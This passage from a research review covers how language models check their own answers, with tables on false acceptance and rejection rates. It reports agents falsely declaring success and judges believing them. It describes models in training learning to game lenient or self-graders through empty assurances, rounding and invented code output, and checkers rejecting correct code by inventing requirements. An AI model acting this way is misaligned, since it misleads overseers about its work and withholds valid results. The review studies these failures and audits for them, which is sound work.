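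The figure was only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also act on the system and see its state. This may have made false claims harder to sustain, but telecom tasks differ from airline and retail tasks in other ways, so Advani treats the explanation as unproven.

Having another model read the conversation did little to catch the false claims. Advani tried five judge models with several prompts and measured how often a judge found a false claim of success more suspicious than a true one, where 0.5 is chance. No combination scored above 0.65, even when the judge had the full task specification. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages, and a person who reads only the agent's final message could make the same mistake.

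*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that agents frequently declared success despite observable failures. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra controlled robot arms in tasks such as inserting a graphics card. An episode did not stop when the robot reached the goal, so the agent had to decide when it was finished, and a separate program scored the result.

### Loops that build on their own verdicts

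A false claim can do more damage when the agent's next piece of work builds on it. Park and Choi (2026) tested this in a small pilot study, *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* An agent edited a website over six cycles to increase sign-ups by simulated visitors. After each cycle, a gate kept the change or restored the previous version. Park and Choi tested three kinds of gate, running each three times. The agent couldn't look up the sign-up count, and only the gate that relied on the count reported it to the agent.

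| Gate | Harmful or useless changes kept | Helpful changes kept | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own verdict | 100% | 100% | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger model that read the changes | 40% | 63% | 100 | 87 |
| The actual count of sign-ups | 0% | 100% | 113 | 113 |

All three versions improved on the website's initial 33 sign-ups. The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the changes had no effect or did harm. When the agent's own verdict decided whether to keep a change, the site got better and then worse again. In one run, sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 in three cycles. The agent then added a line about how popular the product was, which reduced sign-ups by 6, and an extra input box, which reduced them by one more.

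The agent's approval of every change is unsurprising. Park and Choi's first gate kept any change that came with a reason, and an agent trying to raise sign-ups will usually propose changes it expects to help. With this gate, the agent also had no way to learn that visitors in the simulation disliked heavier pages. The failure was therefore due more to missing information than to the agent's having a low standard for accepting its own work.

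A second task supports this reading. It had five requirements that anyone could check by looking at the page, such as a form and 40 to 80 words of text. The stronger model made no mistakes in deciding which changes to keep. When the agent judged its own changes, it still approved all of them, although half achieved nothing.

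## What happens when a model is trained by a grader that accepts near misses?

Training can change how many near misses a model writes, whereas a self-check that filters answers only lets some of the existing ones through. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question and a grader scores each one, often 1 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong". The training program then adjusts the model to make answers that scored above their question's average more likely. The model gets no separate signal about whether an answer is true, so if the grader accepts a wrong answer, training reinforces both that answer and the method that produced it.

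How much harm this does depends on whether the model can learn what the grader wrongly accepts. Suppose a grader accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share g of right ones, at random. A right answer then earns 1 − g on average and a wrong one earns f, so being right is worth

(1 − g) − f = 1 − f − g.

If a grader accepts 30% of wrong answers (f = 0.3) and rejects 10% of right ones (g = 0.1), a right answer earns on average 0.6 points more than a wrong one, instead of 1 point more. Random errors at these rates mostly slow learning, because right answers still earn more. Systematic errors depend on some property of the answer, such as its distance from the true value. A model can learn to produce answers with that property, and f then rises during training.

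### The reward under a 5% tolerance

The sum 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 equals 79.637. A grader with a 5% tolerance accepts anything between about 75.7 and 83.6. A model that rounds each number first gets 332 − 994 + 741 = 79, which is 0.8% off and earns full reward. The table compares this shortcut with careful arithmetic, using invented success rates. The random grader accepts a third of all wrong answers, regardless of the error.

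| | Careful arithmetic | Rounding first |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 70% | 0% |
| Wrong by up to 5% | 10% | 95% |
| Wrong by more than 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Reward from an exact grader | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Reward from the random grader | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Reward with a 5% tolerance | 0.80 | 0.95 |

If the model starts with careful arithmetic, the tolerant grader and the random grader both have a false acceptance rate of 33%, so an audit before training would rate them equally. But only the tolerant grader makes rounding the better strategy. If the model switches to rounding, the tolerant grader's false acceptance rate rises to 95%, even though its rule hasn't changed.

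A model could also keep doing careful arithmetic but stop improving. When the grader accepts every answer to a question, no answer scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from that question. If the model gives four answers per question and the grader accepts 95% of answers, this happens on 81% of questions.

### Training runs with a tolerant grader

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums like this one, with three to six decimal numbers each. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new questions, with four answers per question. A program could compute every true answer, so they could track real accuracy alongside the reward. Their tolerant grader gave full reward to a wrong answer if its relative error was below a threshold of either 10% or 100%. The table shows how often the models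 were exactly right on new questions after training.

| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts errors below 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts errors below 100% | 66.9% | 50.8% |

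Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered the models' scores by 3 and 6 points compared with the exact grader. Accepting only wrong answers within 10% of the true value lowered them by 16 and 39 points. By about step 50, this tolerant grader was accepting nearly all wrong answers, which means almost all the remaining errors were near misses in value. From then on, nearly every answer earned full reward, and progress stalled. Widening the tolerance tenfold made little difference.

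The progress before the stall came partly from the models' answers becoming less random. Untrained Qwen scored 53.3% with less random sampling, so it may have learned little arithmetic from the tolerant graders.

Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted interval, so that the grader accepted errors only above the true value or only below it. The false acceptance rate again rose to nearly 100%, but accuracy was lower than with the full interval, especially for OLMo. They suggest that a one-sided interval pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate. Suppose the true value is 100 and the model's answers vary by up to 2 in either direction around some central value. If the grader accepts 95 to 105, answers centered on 100 always earn full reward. If it accepts only 100 to 105, answers centered on 100 earn reward about half the time, while answers centered on 102.5 always earn it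 but are never correct.

The one-sided grader accepts only some of the answers the two-sided grader accepts, so its false acceptance rate was lower at the start. Training with it still did more damage, because the outcome depends on the errors a model learns to make during training, and the starting rate covers only those it made before.

Graders that accepted any response containing a particular word showed the same thing. When the word was "Certainly", Qwen began its usual working with it and reached 64.3% accuracy. When the word was "python", Qwen wrote out code and invented the output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. Accepting near misses had a milder effect than this because careful arithmetic also earns the reward.

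The effect was not always mild. When Egashira and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model already trained to follow instructions, accuracy declined under every tolerance they tried except the tightest, 0.01%. They suggest that this model could already produce nearly right answers, so rewarding those answers did not push it to improve. That would better explain why accuracy stopped rising than why it fell. Perhaps accuracy drifts down once the reward no longer depends on it.

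### When many questions share the same wrong answer

A grader's errors also matter more when it repeats them across questions. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a network of about 100,000 parameters on 64 products of single-digit numbers. For each question, the grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer, so it always accepted the same share of possible wrong answers. They varied only how many questions had the same accepted wrong answer.

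Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when every question had a different accepted wrong answer. When all 64 questions had the same accepted wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, with individual runs between 2% and 56%. With a larger step size, the share increased in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

The difference arises because all the questions share one set of parameters. Training on a question where the grader accepts the answer 11 tends to make 11 more likely on all questions, and training on one where the grader rejects 11 makes it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the network, the effect of sharing disappeared.

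A numerical tolerance rewards rounding on nearly every question, so it resembles the widely shared mistake. A grader that accepts "Chile" for one footballer from Argentina makes a narrower mistake, which training on other questions might suppress. This is an extrapolation, because the shared mistake in the experiment was one identical answer rather than a type of error such as rounding.

### The error rates of real graders

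The graders above followed rules that the experimenters chose. *Checking the Checkers*, the review of programs and models that mark answers during training, collects error rates for real graders. According to the review, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a language model and a rule-based program on a mathematics benchmark. El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematical solutions. Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) compared a weak judge, which checked answers against lists of criteria, with a panel of stronger models. The last column is 1 − f − g, the average value of being right.

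| Grader | Measured by | False acceptance | False rejection | Value of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, mathematics | Cai and colleagues | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Rule-based program, mathematics | Cai and colleagues | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | El Mansouri and colleagues | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak judge, medical criteria | Mahmoud and colleagues | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
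| Weak judge, science criteria | Mahmoud and colleagues | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

Model graders lean towards accepting in most of these cases, but AceMath-7B-RM leans strongly towards rejecting. Its 2% rate of accepting wrong answers may be too low, because El Mansouri and colleagues created the wrong answers artificially by corrupting solutions. Every value in the last column is well above zero, so random errors at these rates would only slow training.

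Studies in the review differ on whether a model can learn to exploit these errors. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with the weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. They saw no such growth with a strong judge. C. Zhang (2026) trained a model on programming problems with incomplete tests, which pass some wrong programs. The number of wrong programs passed did not grow over 800 steps, and accuracy on held-out tests did not suffer.

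### Models rewarded by their own verdicts

Training a model on its own verdicts can improve its accuracy for a time. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base solve grade-school mathematics problems and then asked it, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost the same as when the model was trained with the real answers. Some of the rise probably came from learning to put the final answer in the required box.

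When Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the answer many times or offering empty assurances that it must be correct. Adding three other models as graders did not stop the collapse, but showing the grader the true answer on 1% of the questions largely prevented it. Similarly, when Egashira and colleagues trained with simulated graders, using the exact grader at every tenth step mostly removed the stall caused by the tolerance.

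In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to make the accepted answers more likely than the rejected ones. Over two rounds, its false acceptance rate (the share of its wrong answers that it accepted) rose from 65% to 91%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. It accepted about 96% of its right answers before and after training, so its sensitivity (d') fell from about 1.4 to 0.5. A frozen copy of the original judge also accepted far more of the new errors than the old ones, so the errors themselves had become more convincing. Training that rewarded exact matches with the answer key did not have this effect.

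The conditions left unusual room for error. Zhou told the model to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy near 20% on problems that it solves 93% of the time when it reasons. The gap between the share of answers a model accepts and the share that are right is

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false acceptance rate − accuracy × false rejection rate,

so it can never exceed 1 − accuracy. In a run that allowed reasoning, the model started at 84% accuracy and the gap after training was only about 9 points, compared with 74 without reasoning. The result also varied by chance. With Gemma 3 12B, the false acceptance rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82% in three runs and did not rise in two others.

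The wording of the judge's prompt also matters, at least for small models. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), Qwen 2.5 7B was trained on puzzles where the goal is to make a target number from a given set of numbers, and a frozen copy of the model judged its answers. With three of the four prompts tested, the model learned to get wrong answers past the judge. With the most explicit prompt, it improved about as much as it did when a program graded the answers. On simple integrals, the judge's false acceptance rate started at around 10% and rose slowly, but the model kept improving. Some of those false acceptances were probably right answers in a format that the checking program couldn't read.

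### From simulated graders to self-graders

The experiments with simulated graders support the claim that a model in self-rewarded training can learn to produce the errors its grader accepts, even if the grader's error rate looks harmless at the start. Zhou's results and the late collapse that Rentschler and Roberts found both fit this claim. The simulations are a poorer guide to how likely or severe the problem is. Egashira and colleagues' graders accepted every answer that fitted the rule, and a self-grader is probably less consistent. When the researchers made the "python" grader accept such answers only half the time, the models no longer exploited it. A self-grader can also change during training, as it did in Rentschler and Roberts' runs.

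The idea that training on self-assessment produces more near misses has even less support. The tolerant grader was designed to reward answers close in value to the right one. The self-graders rewarded persuasive answers, and empty assurances can make even a far miss persuasive. None of the three studies of self-rewarded training reports how far the accepted errors were from the right answers. This would be easy to calculate for Zhou's runs, because the answers are whole numbers and the key is public. If the relative error of the accepted wrong answers shrank from one round to the next, the model would be learning to write near misses. If it stayed the same, the model would only be learning to make its errors look better.

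## What makes self-checking stricter without rejecting right answers?

Any change that makes a model more likely to grade answers as wrong lowers the false acceptance rate but raises the false rejection rate, so a remedy has to be judged by both. In the extreme case, a grader that rejects every answer accepts no wrong ones but also rejects every right one. The table starts with a grader that accepts 98% of right answers and 68% of wrong ones, as Gemma did on trivia. It then shows the effect of raising the grader's threshold in steps while its sensitivity stays the same (a d' of 1.59, from these rounded rates).

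| Threshold raised by | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 6% |
| 1.0 | 30% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 15% | 29% |
| 2.0 | 6% | 48% |

The last increase in the threshold rejects more right answers for each extra error caught than the first does. On a test with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, raising the threshold by 1.0 would catch about ten more errors and reject about nine more right answers. A remedy improves the grader's judgment only if it achieves a pair of rates that no threshold could produce, such as 30% and 2%.

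### Stricter instructions

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to raise the threshold for accepting an answer, but it is also easy to overdo. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a task description and a program that was either correct or buggy. With the shortest prompt, the models only had to say whether the program met the description. With a longer one, they also had to give an explanation, and with the longest, they had to do both and correct the program if their answer was no. The table shows GPT-4o's results on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems.

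| Prompt | Buggy programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2.4% | 26.2% |
| With an explanation | 0% | 58.5% |
| With an explanation and a fix | 0% | 73.2% |

On MBPP, a larger set of Python problems, the longest prompt removed nearly all of GPT-4o's 19 false acceptances but raised its false rejections from 184 to 451.

GPT-4o had almost no leniency to remove. With the shortest prompt on HumanEval, its criterion c was already 0.67, which is a clear lean towards rejecting. Many of the bugs were planted, and Crupi and colleagues' results suggest that planted bugs are easier to catch than natural ones. These models also weren't judging their own errors, where a strict prompt might do more good.

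Results differed for other models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's false rejection rate on HumanEval rose only from 26.2% to 36.0%. Mistral Small became more lenient when it had to explain its judgments, accepting 14.6% of buggy programs instead of 6.7%.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In 48% of them, the model claimed a flaw in the logic, often without an example of an input that makes the program fail. In another 14%, it invented a requirement. Jin and Chen suggest making the model quote the requirement that the code violates and give a concrete counterexample. That would target unsupported rejections without making the model more lenient in general.

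In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models judge olympiad proofs that human experts had already marked. Smaller open models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often, on average, than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. With a strict step-by-step prompt, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but rejected many correct ones, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%.

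Naik and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, sometimes accepted flawed proofs by repeating the faulty reasoning and approving it. At other times it supplied a missing argument without mentioning the gap. This probably makes near misses more likely to be accepted, if closeness means how little repair a proof needs, because a small gap is easy to fill. One of their prompts makes use of this tendency by asking the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed any repair.

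That prompt was one of 12 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found in an automated search. For 137 of 140 flawed proofs, at least one of the 12 led gpt-oss-120b to identify the error correctly. But used alone, some of the prompts caused up to 37.3% of correct proofs to be rejected, and far more would be rejected if each proof had to pass all 12. If each prompt caused 10% of correct proofs to be rejected, independently of the others, 72% of correct proofs would fail at least one.

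A second search therefore looked for a set of prompts and a voting rule that worked well on both correct and flawed proofs. The resulting system uses 12 calls, five with the same general grading prompt and seven with specialised prompts that check, for example, whether each theorem's conditions hold. It accepts a proof if at least eight verdicts are "correct". With this system, gpt-oss-120b accepted about 14% of flawed proofs and rejected about 14% of correct ones, for a d' of about 2.2. Both error rates were lower than with a single prompt, which a change in threshold alone would not achieve.

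Prompt variety seems to matter more than prompt length or number. Merging all the prompts into one long prompt did about as well as the original prompt. Repeating the best single prompt 12 times also did worse than the mixed set, even with the most favourable voting threshold. The search used proofs from one of the three test sets, which may inflate the results on that set, but the gains carried over to the other two sets and to models the search hadn't used.

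### Separating the search for errors from their confirmation

To judge whether a solution is correct, a grader has to find any errors and decide whether they matter. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system that does these in separate steps, so that the search can flag anything suspect without each flag causing a rejection.

1. A model splits the solution in two and splits each half again, unless a part is too small to divide. Together with the full solution, this gives up to seven pieces.
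2. For each piece, the model sees the problem and the whole solution, and lists possible errors in that piece.
3. The system merges identical suspicions.
4. A validator, which is usually the same model with a different prompt, considers one suspected error at a time. It calls the error unreal, minor or substantial, and does this 16 times.
5. The solution's score is the largest share of "substantial" verdicts that any one suspicion received. The system rejects the solution if this score reaches a threshold.

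The threshold is set to catch as many wrong solutions as possible while rejecting no more than a fixed share of right ones, such as 5%. Nie and colleagues compared this method with voting, in which the model judges the whole solution 16 times and the system rejects it if enough verdicts are negative. The table shows the share of wrong solutions that gpt-oss-120b accepted under the 5% limit.

| Test | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
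|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 62% | 30% | 10% |
| Hard2Verify (olympiad-level problems) | 31% | 15% | 17% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 64% | 42% | 38% |

On Putnam100, increasing the number of votes on the whole solution from 16 to 64 left the share of wrong solutions caught at about 40%. OSVerify caught 86% with a similar amount of computation, roughly 128,000 tokens per solution.

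The gain matters most when people review whatever the system accepts. Let p be the share of solutions that are right, f the false acceptance rate and g the false rejection rate. The number of solutions that reviewers must read for each right one they receive is

1 + (1 − p) × f / (p × (1 − g)).

If 10% of solutions are right and g is 5%, the Putnam100 rates give 6.8 solutions with voting and 3.8 with OSVerify.

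These results are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used for the test. In a fairer trial, they set the threshold using 100 other correct Putnam solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 wrong solutions and 2 of 50 right ones. Voting, with its threshold set the same way, rejected no solutions. The 95% interval for 2 out of 50 runs from 1% to 13%, so the trial doesn't establish that OSVerify's false rejection rate is below 5%.

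OSVerify's validator is also meant to accept solutions with only minor errors, which are near misses if closeness means how serious the flaw is. That suits a proof sketch but could be dangerous in a drug dose. The solutions came mostly from people and from models other than the grader, so this was not a test of self-grading.

With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The papers' main conclusions still held after correction, so these errors were also near misses in terms of seriousness. This is good evidence that the method can find subtle errors, but measuring its precision on such papers would also require counting false alarms.

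### When a program does the checking

A model grades its own work most reliably when it can run a program that determines whether the answer is right. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 341 theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every logical step. The models could run Lean repeatedly, within a budget of $200 per theorem, before reporting the theorem as solved or unsolved. An independent grader then checked each proof in a clean copy of the workspace.

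The agents' reports matched the grader's verdict in 2,959 of 2,969 cases. The other ten were false claims of success, so there were no false rejections. The agents failed in 1,369 runs. Even if all 100 runs without a recorded report were among those failures, the false acceptance rate was 10 out of 1,269, or 0.8%. By contrast, the stronger desktop agent in *CURA* claimed completion in 90% of its failures. Lean rejects a proof with one missing step just as it rejects a blank one.

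This accuracy reflects Lean's checking more than the models' judgment, because an agent that has just seen Lean accept its proof only has to report the result. When Arnal and colleagues removed both tools for running Lean, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 4 of 72 theorems instead of 43 or 44, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 1 instead of 36 to 38. The experiment did not measure the accuracy of the models' reports, so it is unclear how well they would grade their proofs without Lean.

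The agents were worse at judging whether they could still find a proof, which Lean can't check. In 835 runs, an agent gave up early and the system prompted it to continue. In 118 of these runs (14%), the agent then produced a valid proof. GPT-6 Astra did so in 12 of its 13 such runs.

Most tasks have no equivalent of Lean, because no program can prove that a footballer comes from Argentina or that a summary is fair. Even in mathematics, Lean checks a proof only against a formal statement, and in this test experts had written and reviewed the statements. If the model also wrote the statement, it could prove something slightly different from what the user wanted, and Lean would still accept the proof.

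Code falls in between, because tests can check some of a program's behaviour. Jin and Chen used tests to reduce the false rejections caused by their longest prompt. When a model rejected a program and offered a fix, they ran both versions. They overturned the rejection if both versions passed and behaved alike, or if only the original passed. On HumanEval, this cut the average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3%, and no model's false acceptance rate rose by more than 2.5 points on any of the three benchmarks. But the tests included the benchmark's own, and a team that already had those could run them without asking a model. The method would probably help less where a model had to write all the tests.

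### Hiding who wrote the answer

When a program can't check the answer, a team can at least remove the cues that make a model favour its own work. The team can present the answer in a new conversation as "a proposed answer", without the earlier reasoning.

Hiding authorship probably has a modest benefit, because it doesn't change what the model has learned about the question. Chae and colleagues found that an "own" label raised ratings whether or not it was true, and neutral wording should remove that effect. But Jin, Zhao and colleagues found that medical models accepted 71% of their own errors in fresh conversations. When Tsui moved models' real, uncorrected errors into the user's turn, the models caught at most 11% of them.

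None of these experiments measures how many right answers a model would reject if the label marking them as its own were hidden or changed. If the label only affects how readily a model accepts an answer, hiding it will make the model reject more answers, including some right ones, as in the lower rows of the table at the start of this section. Neutral wording is safer than attributing the answer to another model, which could make the model too strict (GPT-5.5 gave lower ratings under that label than with no label). Adding "Wait" after an answer and switching to a grader from a different model family also need to be tested on right answers.

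### Training on the right kind of error

Training could make a grader better at telling right answers from wrong ones, instead of just moving its threshold, but this depends on which errors it learns from. Planted errors are the easiest to collect because a program can insert them into thousands of correct answers, and the label "wrong" is nearly always accurate.

Planted errors are a doubtful substitute for a model's own errors, however. GPT-4 Turbo already caught nearly all the bugs that Crupi and colleagues planted, so training it on such bugs would mostly reinforce something it already does well. A model's own errors were plausible enough for it to generate, while a mutation tool picks its changes at random. A higher score on planted errors after training is therefore weak evidence of better self-checking.

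Better training material comes from having the model answer questions whose correct answers are known, and keeping both its right and wrong answers. Supervised training on data that included judgments of such answers worked well for Xie, Liu and Yao. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* also reports that practice on a model's own solutions improved its checking. The model's errors change during training, so the collection needs to be updated as training continues.

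The validator in OSVerify was trained on suspected errors in real solutions. Even when a solution is wrong, a specific criticism of it can be mistaken, so Nie and colleagues screened the suspicions. They showed the reference answer to the untrained validator and kept a suspicion as an example of a substantial error only if at least three of five verdicts agreed. The trained system accepted 10% of wrong solutions on Putnam100 with this screening and 15% without it.

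The measured effect of training on Putnam100 may be exaggerated. All the right solutions in that test are official ones, and models wrote all the wrong ones. Most of the training examples of harmless suspicions also came from Putnam problems, so the validator may have learned partly to trust the style of official solutions. Training brought no gain on Hard2Verify, where models wrote both the right and the wrong solutions. Nie and colleagues instead attribute this to the untrained validator already confirming nearly all the errors the search had found there.

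### When is a revision worth the risk?

False rejections do the most harm when each one triggers a revision. Let q be the chance that a rejected answer is actually right, r the chance that revision fixes a wrong answer, and s the chance that it spoils a right one. Revising raises accuracy on average if

(1 − q) × r > q × s, which is the same as q < r / (r + s).

The right-hand side is the break-even point. Suppose a model correctly answers 70 of 100 questions about company accounts, and revision fixes 20% of its wrong answers but spoils 40% of its right ones. The break-even point is then 0.2 / 0.6, or 33%. The table compares three invented policies.

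| Policy | Right answers revised | Wrong answers revised | Share right (q) | Fixed | Spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate self-check | 7 | 15 | 32% | 3.0 | 2.8 | +0.2 |
| Strict self-check | 14 | 18 | 44% | 3.6 | 5.6 | −2.0 |
| Revise everything | 70 | 30 | 70% | 6.0 | 28.0 | −22.0 |

The strict self-check catches more errors than the moderate one, but it lowers accuracy because too many of the answers it rejects are right.

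The rule changes if some mistakes do more harm than others. Near misses in value often do less harm, since a margin of 12.1% instead of 12.0% may not affect a decision. If spoiling a right figure does three times as much harm as fixing a wrong one does good, the break-even point becomes 0.2 / (0.2 + 3 × 0.4), or 14%. Even the moderate self-check then does more harm than good, and the system should pass rejected answers to a person instead of revising them.

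A self-check can be stricter if the model rarely spoils right answers when it revises them. In Tanveer's experiment, Flash-Lite fixed 9 of the 41 wrong answers it rejected and spoiled 3 of the 18 right ones. At those rates, revision helps as long as fewer than 57% of the rejected answers are right. Only 31% were, so revision helped even though the self-check was too strict. The rates of fixing and spoiling have to come from a trial on labelled answers like those the self-check rejects.

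### An audit that a team can run

A team can measure its own system's leniency by hand-labelling a few hundred answers, drawn from both those the self-grader accepted and those it rejected. Errors may be rare among the accepted answers, so it helps to have a second grader judge them too and to sample more heavily where the two graders disagree. From accepted answers alone, the team can estimate what share of them are wrong, but it can't estimate the false acceptance rate or the false rejection rate.

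Suppose the system has answered 1,000 questions, and reviewers label 170 of the answers.

| Group | Answers | Labelled | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, second grader agrees | 700 | 60 | 3 | 35 |
| Accepted, second grader disagrees | 100 | 60 | 24 | 40 |
| Rejected | 200 | 50 | 35 | 140 |

The estimates scale each group's error rate up to the group's full size. About 75 of the 800 accepted answers are wrong, or 9%. Pooling the 120 labelled answers would give 27 errors, or 23%, because the sample contains too many disputed answers. The false acceptance rate is 75 / (75 + 140), or 35%. The false rejection rate is 60 out of 785 right answers, or 8%. These figures are rough, since each of the three errors in the first row stands for nearly 12.

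Reviewers shouldn't see either grader's verdict, and two people should label any difficult answers. Even expert labels contain mistakes. Nie and colleagues re-examined the 42 solutions in Hard2Verify that experts had labeled fully correct and found that five were wrong.

To find out whether the system favours near misses, reviewers also write down the right answer for each error. The team then computes the distance, using a measure and bins that it chose beforehand, and reports the false acceptance rate in each bin. Suppose the nearest bin, with normalised edit distances up to 0.1, holds 20 errors and the self-grader accepted 6 of them. The rate k is 0.3 and the number of errors n is 20. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is

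[k + z²/2n ± z × √(k(1 − k)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n) = (0.396 ± 0.223) / 1.192,

which runs from 15% to 52%. The self-grader might accept one near miss in seven or more than half of them.

If the model accepted 2 of 20 errors in the farthest bin, the interval for its acceptance rate there would run from 3% to 30%. With so few errors, the observed rates of 30% and 10% could easily differ by chance. With 200 errors in each bin and the same rates, the intervals would be 24% to 37% and 7% to 15%, which would be good evidence of a real difference.

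The formula assumes that every error in a bin was equally likely to be sampled. If the team sampled disputed answers more heavily, it should weight each error by the number of answers it represents. It can then get the interval by repeatedly resampling at random within each group and recalculating the rate. After any change to the prompt, the grader or the model, the team should repeat the audit on new answers and compare both error rates with the earlier ones.
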